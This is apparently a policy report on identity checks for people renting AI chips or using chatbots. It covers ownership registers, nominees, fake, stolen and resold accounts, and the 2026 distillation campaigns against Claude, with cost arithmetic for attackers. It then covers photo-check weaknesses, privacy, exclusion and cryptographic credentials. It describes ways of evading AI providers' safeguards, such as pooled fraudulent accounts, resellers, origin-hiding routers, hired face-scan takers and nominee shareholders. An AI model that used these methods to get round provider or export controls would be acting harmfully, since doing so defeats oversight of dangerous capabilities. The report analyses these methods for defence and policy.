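A data centre that applies the November rule needs the name of a parent company more than the names of people. The legal entity identifier (LEI), a 20-character code that many companies already need to trade in financial markets, comes closer to providing this than most ownership registers do. The public record for each code gives the company's official name and address, and its direct and ultimate parents. A parent is a company that includes the other in its consolidated accounts. Because this is a test of control, the record for Mei Lin's firm, if reported honestly, would name the Shenzhen company even though that company's stake is only 42%.

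BIS could require an LEI from every customer that rents chips above the threshold. The code costs around $100 a year or less, which is little for a company that rents hundreds of chips. But a company doesn't have to name a parent in its LEI record if, for example, a private individual owns it or its country's law forbids disclosure. Swiftdata could truthfully report that a person owned it and that it had no parent company.

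The European Commission proposed a business wallet in November 2025. A company could use it to prove its name and registration number, sign documents and show who may act for it, and public bodies would have to accept it. This would replace emailed scans of incorporation papers, which are easy to forge. A wallet could also carry a signed extract from an ownership register, so that the customer could not alter it before sending it to the data centre. The extract would still be false if the company had lied to the register about its owners.

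### Verified directors and nominees

Linking directors to digital IDs would make it harder for criminals to appoint a director with a stolen passport or an invented name. If each person had one number across all companies, a data centre could see that the director of its new customer also ran forty other companies at the same address, or had run one that BIS had blacklisted. In Estonia, where people can set up a company online with their ID cards, the register already records who signed, but the company still declares its own beneficial owners.

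A nominee is a real person who agrees to act as director or hold shares for somebody else. This is legal in many countries, and some firms sell it as a service. If the Shenzhen company transferred its shares to a friend in Dubai who secretly held them on its behalf, every register would list the friend as the owner, and every calculation in the table would give a Chinese share of zero. The friend would pass any identity check because he would be using his own identity.

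Since June 2025, companies in Singapore have had to report to the company register which of their directors and shareholders are nominees and for whom they act. The public can see who is a nominee, but only the authorities can see whom the nominee acts for. A data centre could at least treat nominee status as a reason to ask who that is. But the rule relies on nominees disclosing their status, and those acting for a barred owner have the most reason to hide it.

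Digital ID can make it riskier for directors and shareholders to lie about who they act for. A data centre could require each director and major shareholder to use their own digital ID to sign a statement that they act for nobody else. If the statement proved false, the signer could hardly claim that someone had forged the signature. This might deter an accountant in Singapore with a licence to lose, but it would do less to deter someone who is paid well and lives where American and Singaporean prosecutors cannot reach him.

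Questions about funding are harder to evade than questions about ownership, because someone has to pay for the chips. A company with $5.7 million in the bank that was ordering billions of dollars' worth of hardware must have had a backer, whoever its shareholders were. A data centre could ask large customers for bank records, loan agreements and contracts with the tenants who will use the chips. These might reveal the Shenzhen company that lends a firm all its money without owning any of its shares.

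## Fake, borrowed and resold accounts

Someone who only wants to use a chatbot needs an account that seems to belong to a customer the AI company accepts, but doesn't need a shell company. There are four main ways to get such an account, and a better ID helps much more against some than others.

An applicant can forge an identity for someone who doesn't exist by inventing a name or, if the company asks for documents, submitting a doctored ID and perhaps a computer-generated face. Other applicants use a real person's identity without consent. In 2025, a US court sentenced an Arizona woman who had helped North Korean programmers get jobs at more than 300 American companies using the stolen identities of 68 Americans. Thieves can also avoid the identity check by taking over an existing account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes hackers who used a stolen API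 key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

Some people pass the identity check with their own genuine document and then lend or sell the account. Qian (2026), who studies the Chinese market for resold AI access, describes agents who travel to poorer countries in Africa and Latin America to recruit people to do this. Her evidence comes partly from informal conversations, but there is a precedent. Traders sold iris scans from Cambodia and Kenya for under $30 each to people who wanted accounts with Worldcoin, a project that uses the iris to tell people apart.

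A verified customer can also keep the account and pass other people's requests through it. In China, services known as "transfer stations" do this on a large scale, charging as little as 10% of the official price. The AI company receives the request from the station's server and does not see who wrote it.

### The campaigns against Claude

The best-documented case involves distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. AI companies often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude, which it does not sell in China. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million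 to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

Anthropic detected the campaigns from the accounts' behaviour. Hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of the same requests tens of thousands of times, although a single request to analyse data would have looked harmless. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent traffic in identical patterns. To work out who was responsible, Anthropic compared internet addresses and the technical data attached to each request. Some of that data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. MiniMax was still collecting data when Anthropic caught it. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

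Banning accounts one at a time achieved little, because resellers replaced them. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

None of these 24,000 accounts had to pass Anthropic's passport check, which began only in April 2026. Before that, according to Qian, registration required a phone number, a foreign credit card and a matching billing address. The accounts are therefore evidence about weak sign-up checks, not about how well document checks work.

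OpenAI and Google reported similar activity in the same month. OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had used third-party routers to hide where their requests came from, according to Taipei Times (2026). Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to extract the reasoning of Google's Gemini model, which Google's systems detected in real time. Google also points out that attackers can do this with legitimate access, in which case there is no false identity to find. By May, Google Threat Intelligence Group was reporting that hackers used software to register accounts automatically and pool them.

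The campaigns against Claude grew after Anthropic introduced ID checks. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told US senators in June that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges since April. By September Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 of these accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. The growth does not prove that the ID checks failed, because Anthropic asks only some customers for documents and has not said how many of these accounts it asked.

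The Chinese newspaper Global Times published a reply, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). In it, Tian Feng, who used to head a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, says that distillation is common across the industry and that Anthropic wants to hold back Chinese AI. Distillation is common, but that does not answer the charge about fake accounts. However, Anthropic is accusing its competitors, and outsiders cannot check most of its evidence. In September, three US security agencies (the NSA, CISA and FBI) backed the accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names all four companies and two others. The agencies may have relied partly on the AI companies' data.

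### What false identities cost an attacker

Suppose an attacker needs Q exchanges and gets q of them from each account before the company closes it. The number of accounts needed is

N = Q ÷ q

If every account needs its own verified identity at a price p, the identities cost

C = p × N = p × Q ÷ q

In the February case, q was 16,000,000 ÷ 24,000, or about 667. This average conceals large differences. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges, so it must have got more than 3,400 from each. Later campaigns varied even more:

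| Campaign in 2026 | Exchanges | Accounts | Exchanges per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, disclosed in February | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | About 667 |
| Xiaomi, March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 270 |
| Alibaba, April to June | Nearly 29 million | 25,000 | About 1,150 |
| Zhipu, ten days in June | 770,609 | 273 | About 2,800 |
| Moonshot, another ten-day period | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 56 |

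These figures only approximate q. Some cover a few days, and an attacker may still have had working accounts when the period ended. Moonshot's low figure could mean that Anthropic closed accounts quickly or that Moonshot spread its traffic across many accounts.

For a rough price, assume that a verified identity costs $30, about the most that traders charged for a Worldcoin iris scan. The 24,000 identities would then have cost $720,000, or 4.5 cents per exchange, which a large AI company could easily afford. The cost depends heavily on whether an identity works more than once and on how soon the company closes an account:

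| Assumption, for 16 million exchanges | Identities needed | Cost at an assumed $30 each |
|---|---|---|
| One identity can open ten accounts | 2,400 | $72,000 |
| One identity can open one account | 24,000 | $720,000 |
| One account per identity, and the company closes accounts ten times sooner | 240,000 | $7.2 million |

The last figure is probably too low. Finding 240,000 people who will sell their identity is much harder than finding 2,400, so the price would rise as the supply ran out.

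An identity check would hurt some resellers far more than others. Qian describes resellers opening accounts in bulk to collect a $5 free credit on each, and splitting a $200 subscription among several users. If each new account required an identity that cost $30, the first method would lose $25 per account. The second would hardly be affected, because the reseller pays for the identity once and can keep selling shares of the subscription for months.

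The cost also does not deter someone who needs very few exchanges, because that person needs at most one account and can share it. Anthropic found a reseller's account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of them spent about an hour using Claude to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox.

Some laboratories may not need accounts of their own. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, which had obtained them from apps and routing services that log their users' activity. Those users may all have been who they claimed to be, so identity checks might not have prevented the sales.

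### How well photo checks catch fakes

The price p is that of the cheapest false identity that works. In 2024 the news site 404 Media paid $15 for an AI-generated picture of an ID and used it to pass a cryptocurrency exchange's identity check. If half of such pictures pass, an attacker spends an average of $30 per account. If one in ten passes, the average is $150, much more than the $30 paid to a real person for an iris scan. A photo check that catches well over half of forgeries may therefore already be pushing attackers towards paying real people, although the price of an iris scan is only a loose guide to what they would charge for a passport check.

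One success at one exchange does not show how often such attempts succeed, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes error rates for its checks. Official tests cover parts of the process. NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (2023) tested how well 82 programs from 45 developers detect nine types of attack made in front of a camera, such as masks and photographs. Some programs were good at catching two or three types, but none caught them all. The test did not cover images fed directly into the software, which is how a fraudster would normally submit a synthetic face.

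Detectors of synthetic images also do worse outside the laboratory. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues, 2025) tested open-source detectors on deepfakes that people circulated in 2024. On a standard measure of accuracy, the detectors scored 45% lower for images and 50% lower for video than on older test sets. The study's commercial detectors did better. Most of the deepfakes were not selfies for identity checks. The drop may be smaller in those checks, because the company can ask the user to move or change the lighting.

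Photo checks also turn away genuine customers. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification technologies across demographics* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) tested five commercial products on 3,991 people. One of the better products wrongly rejected 10.5% of them, give or take 4.5 percentage points. At that rate, a company checking a million honest customers would refuse about 105,000 of them at the first attempt.

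### What a signed credential would stop

A signed national credential prevents most forgery, because a forger can't produce the state's signature. This works only if the company stops accepting photographs of identity documents from anyone who could use a credential instead. If it accepts a German digital wallet from one customer and a photograph of a Brazilian passport from another, forgers will fake the passport photograph. Few countries have a digital ID that a foreign AI company can use, so photographs will probably remain the weak point for years.

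A forger can also deceive the office that issues the document by submitting a morph, a portrait that blends two faces so that software may match both people to it. If the office accepts the morph, both people can use the same genuine passport, and its signature will be valid. According to NIST guidance from August 2025, software that examines a single photo can catch up to 100% of morphs, with 1% false alarms, if its developers trained it on morphs from the same tool. With an unfamiliar tool, the detection rate can fall well below 40%. Software that compares the photo with a second, trustworthy picture of the applicant caught 72% to 90% of morphs. An office can avoid most of the problem by taking the picture itself.

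A digital identity credential helps a good deal to stop people signing up with stolen identities, because a scan of somebody else's passport is no longer enough. It does not protect a customer whose API key has leaked.

A national digital ID does not stop people from lending or selling their accounts, because the seller is a real person with a real ID and every signature is valid. It can raise the price of an account, especially if the ID also controls the seller's bank account, as Sweden's BankID does. If the company can tell that two accounts belong to the same person, a seller can also sell to each buyer's network only once. But a more reliable ID may also make a sold account more valuable, because the company trusts the account more.

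A credential does not stop a verified customer from passing access to other people. It correctly confirms the customer's name but does not identify those people.

| Failure | Effect of a signed credential | What still has to catch the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Forged identity | Removes most of it, if the company refuses photographs | Careful enrolment by the issuer |
| Stolen identity | Makes sign-up much harder for the thief | Repeated login; detection of leaked API keys |
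| Lent or sold identity | Raises the price | Repeated checks; limits on use; monitoring |
| Access passed on | None | Monitoring; limits on use |

### Logins, limits and monitoring

Requiring the national credential at every login would hinder people who buy accounts. Face scans at unpredictable times would be even harder to evade, because the seller would have to be available whenever the company asked for one. But a seller can charge for each scan. In April 2026 Anthropic discovered a network of dating apps that ran thousands of fake profiles on Claude and paid real people to take the video calls that users demanded as proof. A reseller with thousands of accounts could similarly hire people to take the face scans, though this would increase its costs every month instead of only at sign-up.

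Limits on use reduce q directly, but 667 exchanges is not many. A programmer's coding agent can send that many requests in a day or two, so a limit low enough to hinder the February campaign would also interrupt ordinary work. Alibaba's accounts were more conspicuous, averaging roughly 850 exchanges a day at the peak. A company could set a low limit for new accounts and raise it for customers who verify their identity or build up a normal history. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for accounts that jump to maximum use as soon as they open, and for subscriptions with usage typical of a whole company. They found that Chinese companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers.

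Monitoring can link accounts that each look normal, and Anthropic used it to find the campaigns. It also produces many false alarms, because fraudulent accounts are rare. Suppose a company has 100 million accounts, of which 24,000 are fraudulent, and its software catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the others. It will flag 21,600 fraudulent accounts and about 100,000 honest ones, so banning every flagged account would mostly punish honest people.

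An identity check is more useful at this point than at sign-up, because honest customers who have been flagged can clear themselves and other customers don't have to be checked. Anthropic takes roughly this approach. It can require users to verify their identity when it detects signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans those who fail. A cheap, reliable national credential would let more of the 100,000 honest users pass. Someone who had bought an account from a cooperative seller might also pass, so the company would still have to consider the behaviour that prompted the check.

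Qian doubts that monitoring can keep up. A harmful task split among several accounts leaves little trace, and resellers can replace banned accounts within hours. Anthropic tries to overcome this by tracing a whole network of accounts to one organisation and acting against all of them together, with uneven results. In May 2026 it banned a platform that gave researchers in unsupported regions access to Claude, including virologists at military institutes. The operator was back within days, and within weeks was using subscriptions registered to new identities. In testimony to a US Senate committee, Toner (2026) says the leading companies have had "mixed success" against misuse and have to balance prevention against easy access to their products.

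AI companies can also make each account less useful to an attacker without knowing who is using it. Claude now summarises its reasoning before showing it, which makes its answers less useful for training other models. The NSA, CISA and FBI go further and recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. This is riskier, because an honest customer flagged by mistake could get worse answers and never find out. Safeguards in the model seem to have worked in at least one case. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities, gave up, and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's model because their safeguards were weaker.

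## Privacy, exclusion and less intrusive checks

An AI company that has checked a customer's passport can link that person's legal name to everything they type. People ask chatbots about a lump they have found, a tax return they falsified or a protest they are planning in a country that jails protesters. Chat logs can reveal more than bank records, which might show a payment to a clinic but not the symptoms. Many subscribers have already given their name with a payment card, so the people with the most privacy to lose are those using a free account and an email address that doesn't identify them.

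A company can promise to delete conversations, but a court may require it to keep them. In May 2025 a US court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to retain chats that its users had deleted, and the order stayed in force for more than four months. Even without the chats, the record of a check can be revealing. Bellovin (2025) points out in *Privacy-Preserving Age Verification—and Its Limitations* that if a country requires age checks only for pornography, anyone in the checking company's database evidently wanted to view some. Checks for a chatbot for people with HIV would create the same problem.

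### Stolen documents

In October 2025 the chat platform Discord said that hackers might have obtained ID photos of about 70,000 users, according to SecurityWeek. The hackers claimed to have more than 2.1 million. Discord blamed a contractor, 5CA, which denied handling the IDs or being hacked, according to Proton, a company that sells privacy software.

The users had sent Discord their documents to appeal against decisions about their age. Anthropic's ID check would also let users appeal, and a spokesperson said it was for a small group with flagged accounts, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). Discord's experience shows that even an appeals process can build up a large store of documents.

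A far bigger theft hit IDScan, a Louisiana company that checks driving licences for car-rental firms, cannabis shops and other businesses. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported on 1 September that a dark-web site was selling scans of more than 153 million US and Canadian licences. The journalist Brian Krebs found his own licence there, photographed in ordinary, infrared and ultraviolet light. The timestamp on the images matched a day in June 2025 when he had handed the licence to a car-rental clerk.

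Three days later, IDScan confirmed a breach on a web page it had told search engines not to list (Smalley, 2026, *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver's license scans*). It later told the state of Illinois that hackers had been in its systems for at least five months and that the theft affected 13 to 15 million people (Whittaker, 2026, *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach*). If this estimate and the sellers' figure were both right, the average victim would have had more than ten scans on sale, which seems high. IDScan calls its estimate preliminary and has not seen the complete set of stolen data.

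Such a leak is especially dangerous for people in hiding, for example from a violent partner, because they cannot easily change their faces. It also weakens other companies' identity checks. A criminal can submit a scan stolen from one company to any other that accepts a photo of a licence, and may then only have to fake the selfie.

### The dispute over Persona

In February 2026, three security researchers found nearly 2,500 files from Persona, a contractor for OpenAI and Anthropic, openly accessible on a server approved for US government work. *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the code showed the software could run 269 checks. It could compare faces with watchlists, look for politicians and search for bad press in 14 categories, including terrorism and espionage. Malwarebytes' *Age verification vendor Persona left frontend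 exposed, researchers say* adds that Persona can keep names, faces, ID numbers and device details for up to three years.

Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, replied that the files were a readable version of code that already runs on every user's device. He said the 269 checks were options and that a client might not need them all. He also denied any relationship with the US immigration agency ICE or with Palantir, a data-analysis company that works for security agencies. Critics had suspected a connection because a firm run by Peter Thiel, who co-founded Palantir, had invested in Persona. Song said Persona was seeking government approval so that it could sell checks on employees.

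The researchers had found code, not customers' documents, so the episode was much less serious than the thefts from Discord and IDScan. Song's reply is reasonable in that code shows only what software can do, but users still can't tell which checks a particular client has switched on. Accounts also differ on how long Persona keeps data. Song said Persona deleted Discord users' data immediately after each check, while a Discord help page had said Persona might keep it for up to seven days. If each client chooses its own settings, OpenAI and Anthropic could settle much of the argument by publishing theirs.

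### Would a state credential reveal less?

Supporters of digital ID see such thefts as an argument for it. *More than 170M ID scans for sale on dark web* (McConvey, 2026) says the IDScan breach strengthens the case for privacy-preserving credentials. A photo of a passport gives a company the holder's name, birth date, birthplace, nationality, passport number and face, even if the company needs only the nationality. A digital wallet can send the nationality alone. If hackers later steal the company's copy, they cannot use it to pass another check, because each check requires a new signature from the holder's phone.

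This argument depends on companies asking for less when they can. *Verifying Trust in Digital ID Is Still Incomplete* (2025), a post on the Deeplinks blog of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objects that a company may ask for too much, store the answers or sell them. The EU makes companies register the attributes they intend to request, so regulators can at least compare these with the actual requests.

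Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) raised a broader objection before a House subcommittee in July 2026. In his testimony, *Emerging Fraud Threats and the Evolving Fraud Landscape* (Stanley, 2026), he accepts that disclosing a single attribute can protect privacy better than showing a physical card. But he argues that companies mostly ask for proof of identity online only when they have to, because it is currently slow and expensive, and that many more would ask if it took one tap. People might then reveal more overall, even if they revealed less in each check. Stanley therefore wants legal limits on when a company may demand ID.

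Stanley also warns that an issuer could learn where people use their IDs. When someone shows a plastic licence in a wine shop, the state that issued it normally doesn't find out. But the international standard for mobile driving licences has included an optional mode in which a company fetches the data from the licensing agency's server instead of the holder's phone, so the agency learns which company is asking about whom. Stanley says it is unclear whether the latest version keeps such provisions, partly because the standard is under copyright and nobody may post it online. He prefers a system that Utah is building.

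Stanley wants people to keep the right to use a physical document. OpenAI and Anthropic currently accept only physical documents, so their customers cannot use a digital ID instead.

### People whom a check shuts out

Around 850 million people have no official identity document, and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity they can use online, according to figures cited in *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig et al., 2024). Refugees may have particular trouble getting or keeping a credential. For example, someone who fled without a passport is unlikely to be able to ask the embassy of the government they fled for a new one.

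Identity checks can exclude people in rich countries too. According to Stanley, about one in ten Americans has no smartphone, and among those over 65 the share is more than a fifth. Bellovin imagines a retiree in the rural United States who doesn't drive. To get a photo ID, this person must order their birth certificate, perhaps from another state, find other papers such as utility bills, and persuade a relative to drive them 80 kilometres to a licensing office. Even then, they may only have access to a library computer, where they can't safely store a private key.

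In India, identity checks have failed for people who were enrolled. Hard manual work and old age wear down fingerprints, and poor internet connections can also stop a match. The government's Economic Survey for 2016–17 cited estimated failure rates of 5% in one district of Andhra Pradesh, 37% in Rajasthan and 49% in Jharkhand. These figures are old, and India has since made more use of face scans and one-time codes.

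The economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar studied fingerprint checks for subsidised food in Jharkhand, which the state had introduced in randomly chosen areas first. The checks alone did not reduce theft from the programme, and they cut benefits by 10% for people who had not previously linked an Aadhaar number. Losing access to a chatbot is much less serious than losing food, but the study shows that a check can hurt honest people without reducing abuse.

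Small error rates also add up. If a check wrongly rejects 1% of 100 million honest users, it shuts out

0.01 × 100,000,000 = 1,000,000 people

A second attempt would reduce this to 10,000 if each failure were pure chance. But a worn fingerprint or a damaged passport will probably fail again, so the real number would be in between. A company can reduce it further by offering a different kind of check, such as a video call with staff. This is affordable for 10,000 people but much less so for a million.

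A government can also exclude someone deliberately. Stanley warns that officials might revoke the digital IDs of political opponents, and Bellovin makes a similar point about authoritarian states. If AI companies relied on these IDs, anyone whose ID was revoked would lose access to their models too. Revocation can also reveal private information. *A Risk Assessment Framework for Digital Identification Systems* (2025) notes that a revoked driving licence may suggest a conviction for drunk driving.

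### Proving one fact and hiding the rest

The simplest technical remedy is selective disclosure, which means showing one attribute from a credential without the others. In a common version, it works like this:

1. The issuer adds a different random number to each attribute and computes a hash of each pair.
2. It signs the list of hashes and gives the holder the attributes, the random numbers and the signed list.
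3. The holder sends a company the signed list, one attribute and the random number that belongs to it.
4. The company hashes the attribute and number, and looks for the result in the list.

The random numbers are necessary because some attributes have few possible values. There are only about 200 nationalities, so without them a company could hash every nationality and see which one matched.

Selective disclosure alone does not stop tracking. The signed list looks the same every time, so two companies can compare their copies and see that they have the same customer. Germany avoids this by giving each wallet many different versions of the list, which the wallet uses only once each. But the issuer made all the versions, so it could still identify the customer if a company showed it one.

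A zero-knowledge proof can prevent this too, because it lets someone prove a fact without showing the data behind it. A toy example shows how this is possible. Suppose a customer called Ana has a secret number x = 7. Her public number is y = 2^7 mod 23 = 13, where "mod 23" again means the remainder after dividing by 23. She wants to convince a company that she knows x without revealing it:

1. Ana picks a new random number, r = 4, and sends 2^4 mod 23 = 16.
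2. The company replies with a random challenge, c = 3.
3. Ana computes r + c × x = 4 + 3 × 7 = 25 and sends the remainder after dividing by 11, which is 3. (Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps here, so 3 works as well as 25.)
4. The company calculates 2^3 mod 23 = 8 from her answer and 16 × 13^3 mod 23 = 8 from the other numbers. The results match.

The company cannot work back from Ana's answer to x because it doesn't know r. An impostor who guesses the challenge in advance can prepare an answer to it, but will almost certainly fail if the company picks a different one. With numbers this small, anyone could find x by trying every possibility, so real systems use numbers dozens of digits long.

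This proof still shows the company Ana's public number, which identifies her. With a more elaborate proof, Ana can hide that number too. She can prove that her secret matches one of the public numbers on the issuer's list without showing which one, or that the birth date in a signed credential is more than 18 years ago.

### One pseudonym for each service

An AI company that wants to keep out people it has banned must be able to recognise them, though it doesn't need their names. Ana's phone can create a pseudonym for this purpose from her secret and the name of the service:

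pseudonym = F(secret, service name)

F is a function that anyone can compute but that is infeasible to reverse. Ana has one fixed pseudonym at Anthropic and another at OpenAI, and the companies cannot link the two without her secret. She also sends a zero-knowledge proof that she used the secret in her credential, so if Anthropic bans her pseudonym, she cannot get another there with the same credential.

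India's Aadhaar tokens also differ from company to company, but a central authority issues them and could link them. In Ana's case, her phone does the calculation, so even the issuer can't track her from one company to another.

The ban lasts only as long as the user keeps the same secret. If Ana's credential expires after a year and the issuer lets her choose a new secret, she can return under a new pseudonym. The issuer could insist that she keep the old secret, but refusing to replace lost secrets would shut out some honest people who lose the phones that hold them. If the issuer does replace lost secrets, some banned users will be able to return.

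### Personhood credentials

Adler and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft and Oxford, combined these ideas in August 2024. They proposed personhood credentials, with which people could show websites that they are human without saying who they are. The aim was to stop one person from running thousands of fake accounts with AI. The system has to meet two conditions:

- Each issuer gives a person at most one credential.
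- Nobody can trace or link the holder's activity through the credential, even if issuers and websites work together.

An issuer could use existing identity documents, biometrics or people who vouch for each other to check for duplicates. A government could, for example, offer one credential to everyone with a tax number and record only that the number had been used. Adler and colleagues want several issuers to compete, so that no single one can cut a person off. Having several issuers weakens bans, since somebody with credentials from five accepted issuers could open five accounts, one after another. That is still far fewer than the thousands of accounts in the campaigns against Claude.

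Critics mostly accept that the cryptography would work but doubt the people and institutions around it. On a mailing list of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body, van Deventer pointed out that people might present their credentials on behalf of an AI system, and asked whether a limit of, for example, ten uses a day would help. Downes, a Canadian writer on education technology, thought abuse was almost certain because a check that someone is a person could easily become a check that they are an adult, and then that they are a citizen. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) adds that people who cannot refuse have not really consented, and that a mistake involving biometrics could exclude someone permanently.

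Adler and colleagues anticipated some of this. They suggest limiting the number of accounts per credential, and warn that people may speak less freely if they merely believe that somebody can identify them. They also expect less harm if people can use the basic service without a credential and need one only for extra features.

Parts of the idea are already in use. In 2025 Google added zero-knowledge proofs of age to its phone wallet. Worldcoin, the iris-scanning project, comes closest to the whole proposal. It computes a separate pseudonym for each service, but several governments have restricted it over its data collection.

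A related technique, Privacy Pass, uses single-use tokens. A phone creates a random token and disguises it, and the issuer signs it without seeing what it is. The phone then removes the disguise and later uses the token. The signature is still valid, but the issuer cannot tell whose token it was. According to Mozilla (2026), the maker of the Firefox browser, Apple already uses this technique to authenticate users without linking their activity to their identity in Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI requests from Apple's devices. However, Apple gives the tokens to its own customers, decides for itself who gets them, and does not have to enforce a rule about nationality.

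### What privacy costs the provider

Anthropic found the distillation campaigns described earlier by linking accounts and sharing information with other companies. Techniques that prevent tracking would have made this harder. If Anthropic banned someone for asking how to make a virus more dangerous, he would look like a new customer to OpenAI. If he succeeded with another company's model, the police could not get his name from a pseudonym. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that a personhood credential alone does not identify anyone a victim could sue.

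| What the company receives | Keep out a banned user | Share bans | Find the user's name | Track the user across companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passport photo | Usually | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Separate pseudonym for each company | Yes, until the secret changes | No | No | No |
| One pseudonym for all AI companies | Yes, until the secret changes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Single-use tokens | Only if the issuer stops supplying them | No | No | No |
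| Credential with a hidden score | Only if it reacts quickly | Yes | No | No |

These entries cover only what the credential itself allows. A company may still recognise a customer by their payment card, internet address or something they mention in a chat. A pseudonym therefore gives little protection to subscribers who pay with a card in their own name.

The companies could share bans by agreeing on a common service name, such as "frontier AI", so that Ana's phone would compute the same pseudonym for all of them. As with South Korea's common code, this would let them recognise each other's banned users but also pool what they know about everyone else. A mistaken ban would also apply at every company. The Russian in New Zealand who lost his Claude account could still turn to a competitor, which a shared ban would have prevented. A common pseudonym would be easier to justify for the few thousand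 people who apply for access to hacking abilities than for everyone who uses a chatbot.

Mozilla is working with Cloudflare, Google's Chrome team and others on a design that might let websites share bans without tracking users. A business that already knows the user, such as a phone company, vouches for them without revealing its own name. The user then receives a credential containing a hidden score. Each website they visit can check that the score is high enough and raise or lower it, but can't see the score itself or where else the credential has been used. Several websites can share the system, so bad behaviour on one reduces access to all of them.

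The design, called PACT, is still a sketch, and Mozilla wants it mainly for limiting automated traffic. It would suit AI companies less well, because a website can punish a user only while it is handling their credential. Once the website has returned an updated credential, it can no longer tell whose it was. A company that blocks a dangerous request immediately could lower the user's score at the same time. But if it took three weeks to notice that hundreds of harmless-looking requests belonged to one campaign, it would be too late to lower the score.

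### Identity escrow

Identity escrow keeps a user's name hidden unless a court or another authority orders its release. Bellovin mentions it as an optional part of a credential scheme by the cryptographers Jan Camenisch and Anna Lysyanskaya. Applied to AI access, it could work as follows:

1. An issuer checks Ana's identity and records her name beside an identifier.
2. When she opens an account, her phone encrypts the identifier so that only an independent escrow agent can read it. It also sends a zero-knowledge proof that the encrypted identifier is really hers.
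3. The AI company stores the encrypted identifier, which it cannot read.
4. If a court orders her identification, the company gives the encrypted identifier to the agent. The agent decrypts it, and the issuer looks up the name.

This would solve much of the tracing problem and would clearly be better than storing passport scans. Hackers who broke into the AI company would find only encrypted identifiers, and curious employees could not look up a celebrity's conversations.

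One objection is that anyone who stole both the agent's key and the issuer's records could identify every user, including those who signed up years earlier. Several organisations could each hold part of the key, so that a thief would need, for example, three parts out of five. This would not help against a government that could compel three of them to hand over their parts. In 1993 the United States proposed a similar arrangement for encrypted phone calls, called the Clipper chip, in which two federal agencies would each hold half of every key. Civil-liberties groups and technology companies opposed it, a researcher found a way around the escrow, and the government abandoned it within a few years.

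The legal safeguard may also weaken. An escrow system that begins with terrorism cases could later cover copyright claims or insults to a president, with no new technology needed. Users cannot predict which laws will apply in ten years, so some may avoid sensitive questions even if the escrow agent never reveals a name. The agent could publish the number and type of orders it receives, which would at least make any expansion visible.

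Escrow would also often identify the wrong person. If a student in Nairobi sells her verified account to a reseller, the agent will still name the student. Investigators could ask her who bought it, but she may know only a username on a messaging app. The system would therefore reliably identify ordinary users who signed up as themselves, but careful criminals would remain hard to find.

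## Recognition and enforcement across borders

A cloud company in Toronto can check the digital credential of an applicant in Helsinki only if it has the Finnish issuer's public key. The company also has to know how carefully Finland identifies people, where to check whether the credential is still valid, and whether the law lets a Canadian company use it. For an applicant in Nairobi, the company has to find out the same things about Kenya. EU member states have largely solved this problem among themselves, more through law than through new technology.

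### How EU states recognise each other's IDs

Under eIDAS, a member state that wants others to accept its electronic ID must describe the scheme to them at least six months before notifying the European Commission. Experts from the other states can examine the scheme in that time. The Commission then publishes the scheme in the EU's Official Journal. Within 12 months of publication, public bodies elsewhere in the EU must accept the ID for online services that require a "substantial" or "high" level of assurance, if the ID meets the required level.

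States connect their schemes through gateways. If an Estonian wants to use a Spanish government website, the site sends her through a Spanish gateway to an Estonian one. She logs in there as usual, and Estonia returns her name, date of birth and an identifier. The 2015 rules for these gateways do not require the returned data to include nationality, so a nationality check would need another source.

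Estonia is liable for losses it causes by breaking its duties under this system, whether intentionally or through negligence. If hackers compromise the scheme, Estonia has to suspend foreign logins without delay. Spanish officials can rely on a scheme they did not build, because they have seen how it works and another government is responsible for it.

The new EU wallet will make recognition easier for private companies, since they can check a credential's signature themselves instead of going through a gateway. But a company has to register in the member state where it is established, and EU law doesn't clearly provide for companies with no office in the EU. The large American AI companies can register through their European subsidiaries, while the cloud company in Toronto might need an intermediary.

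### Beyond the EU

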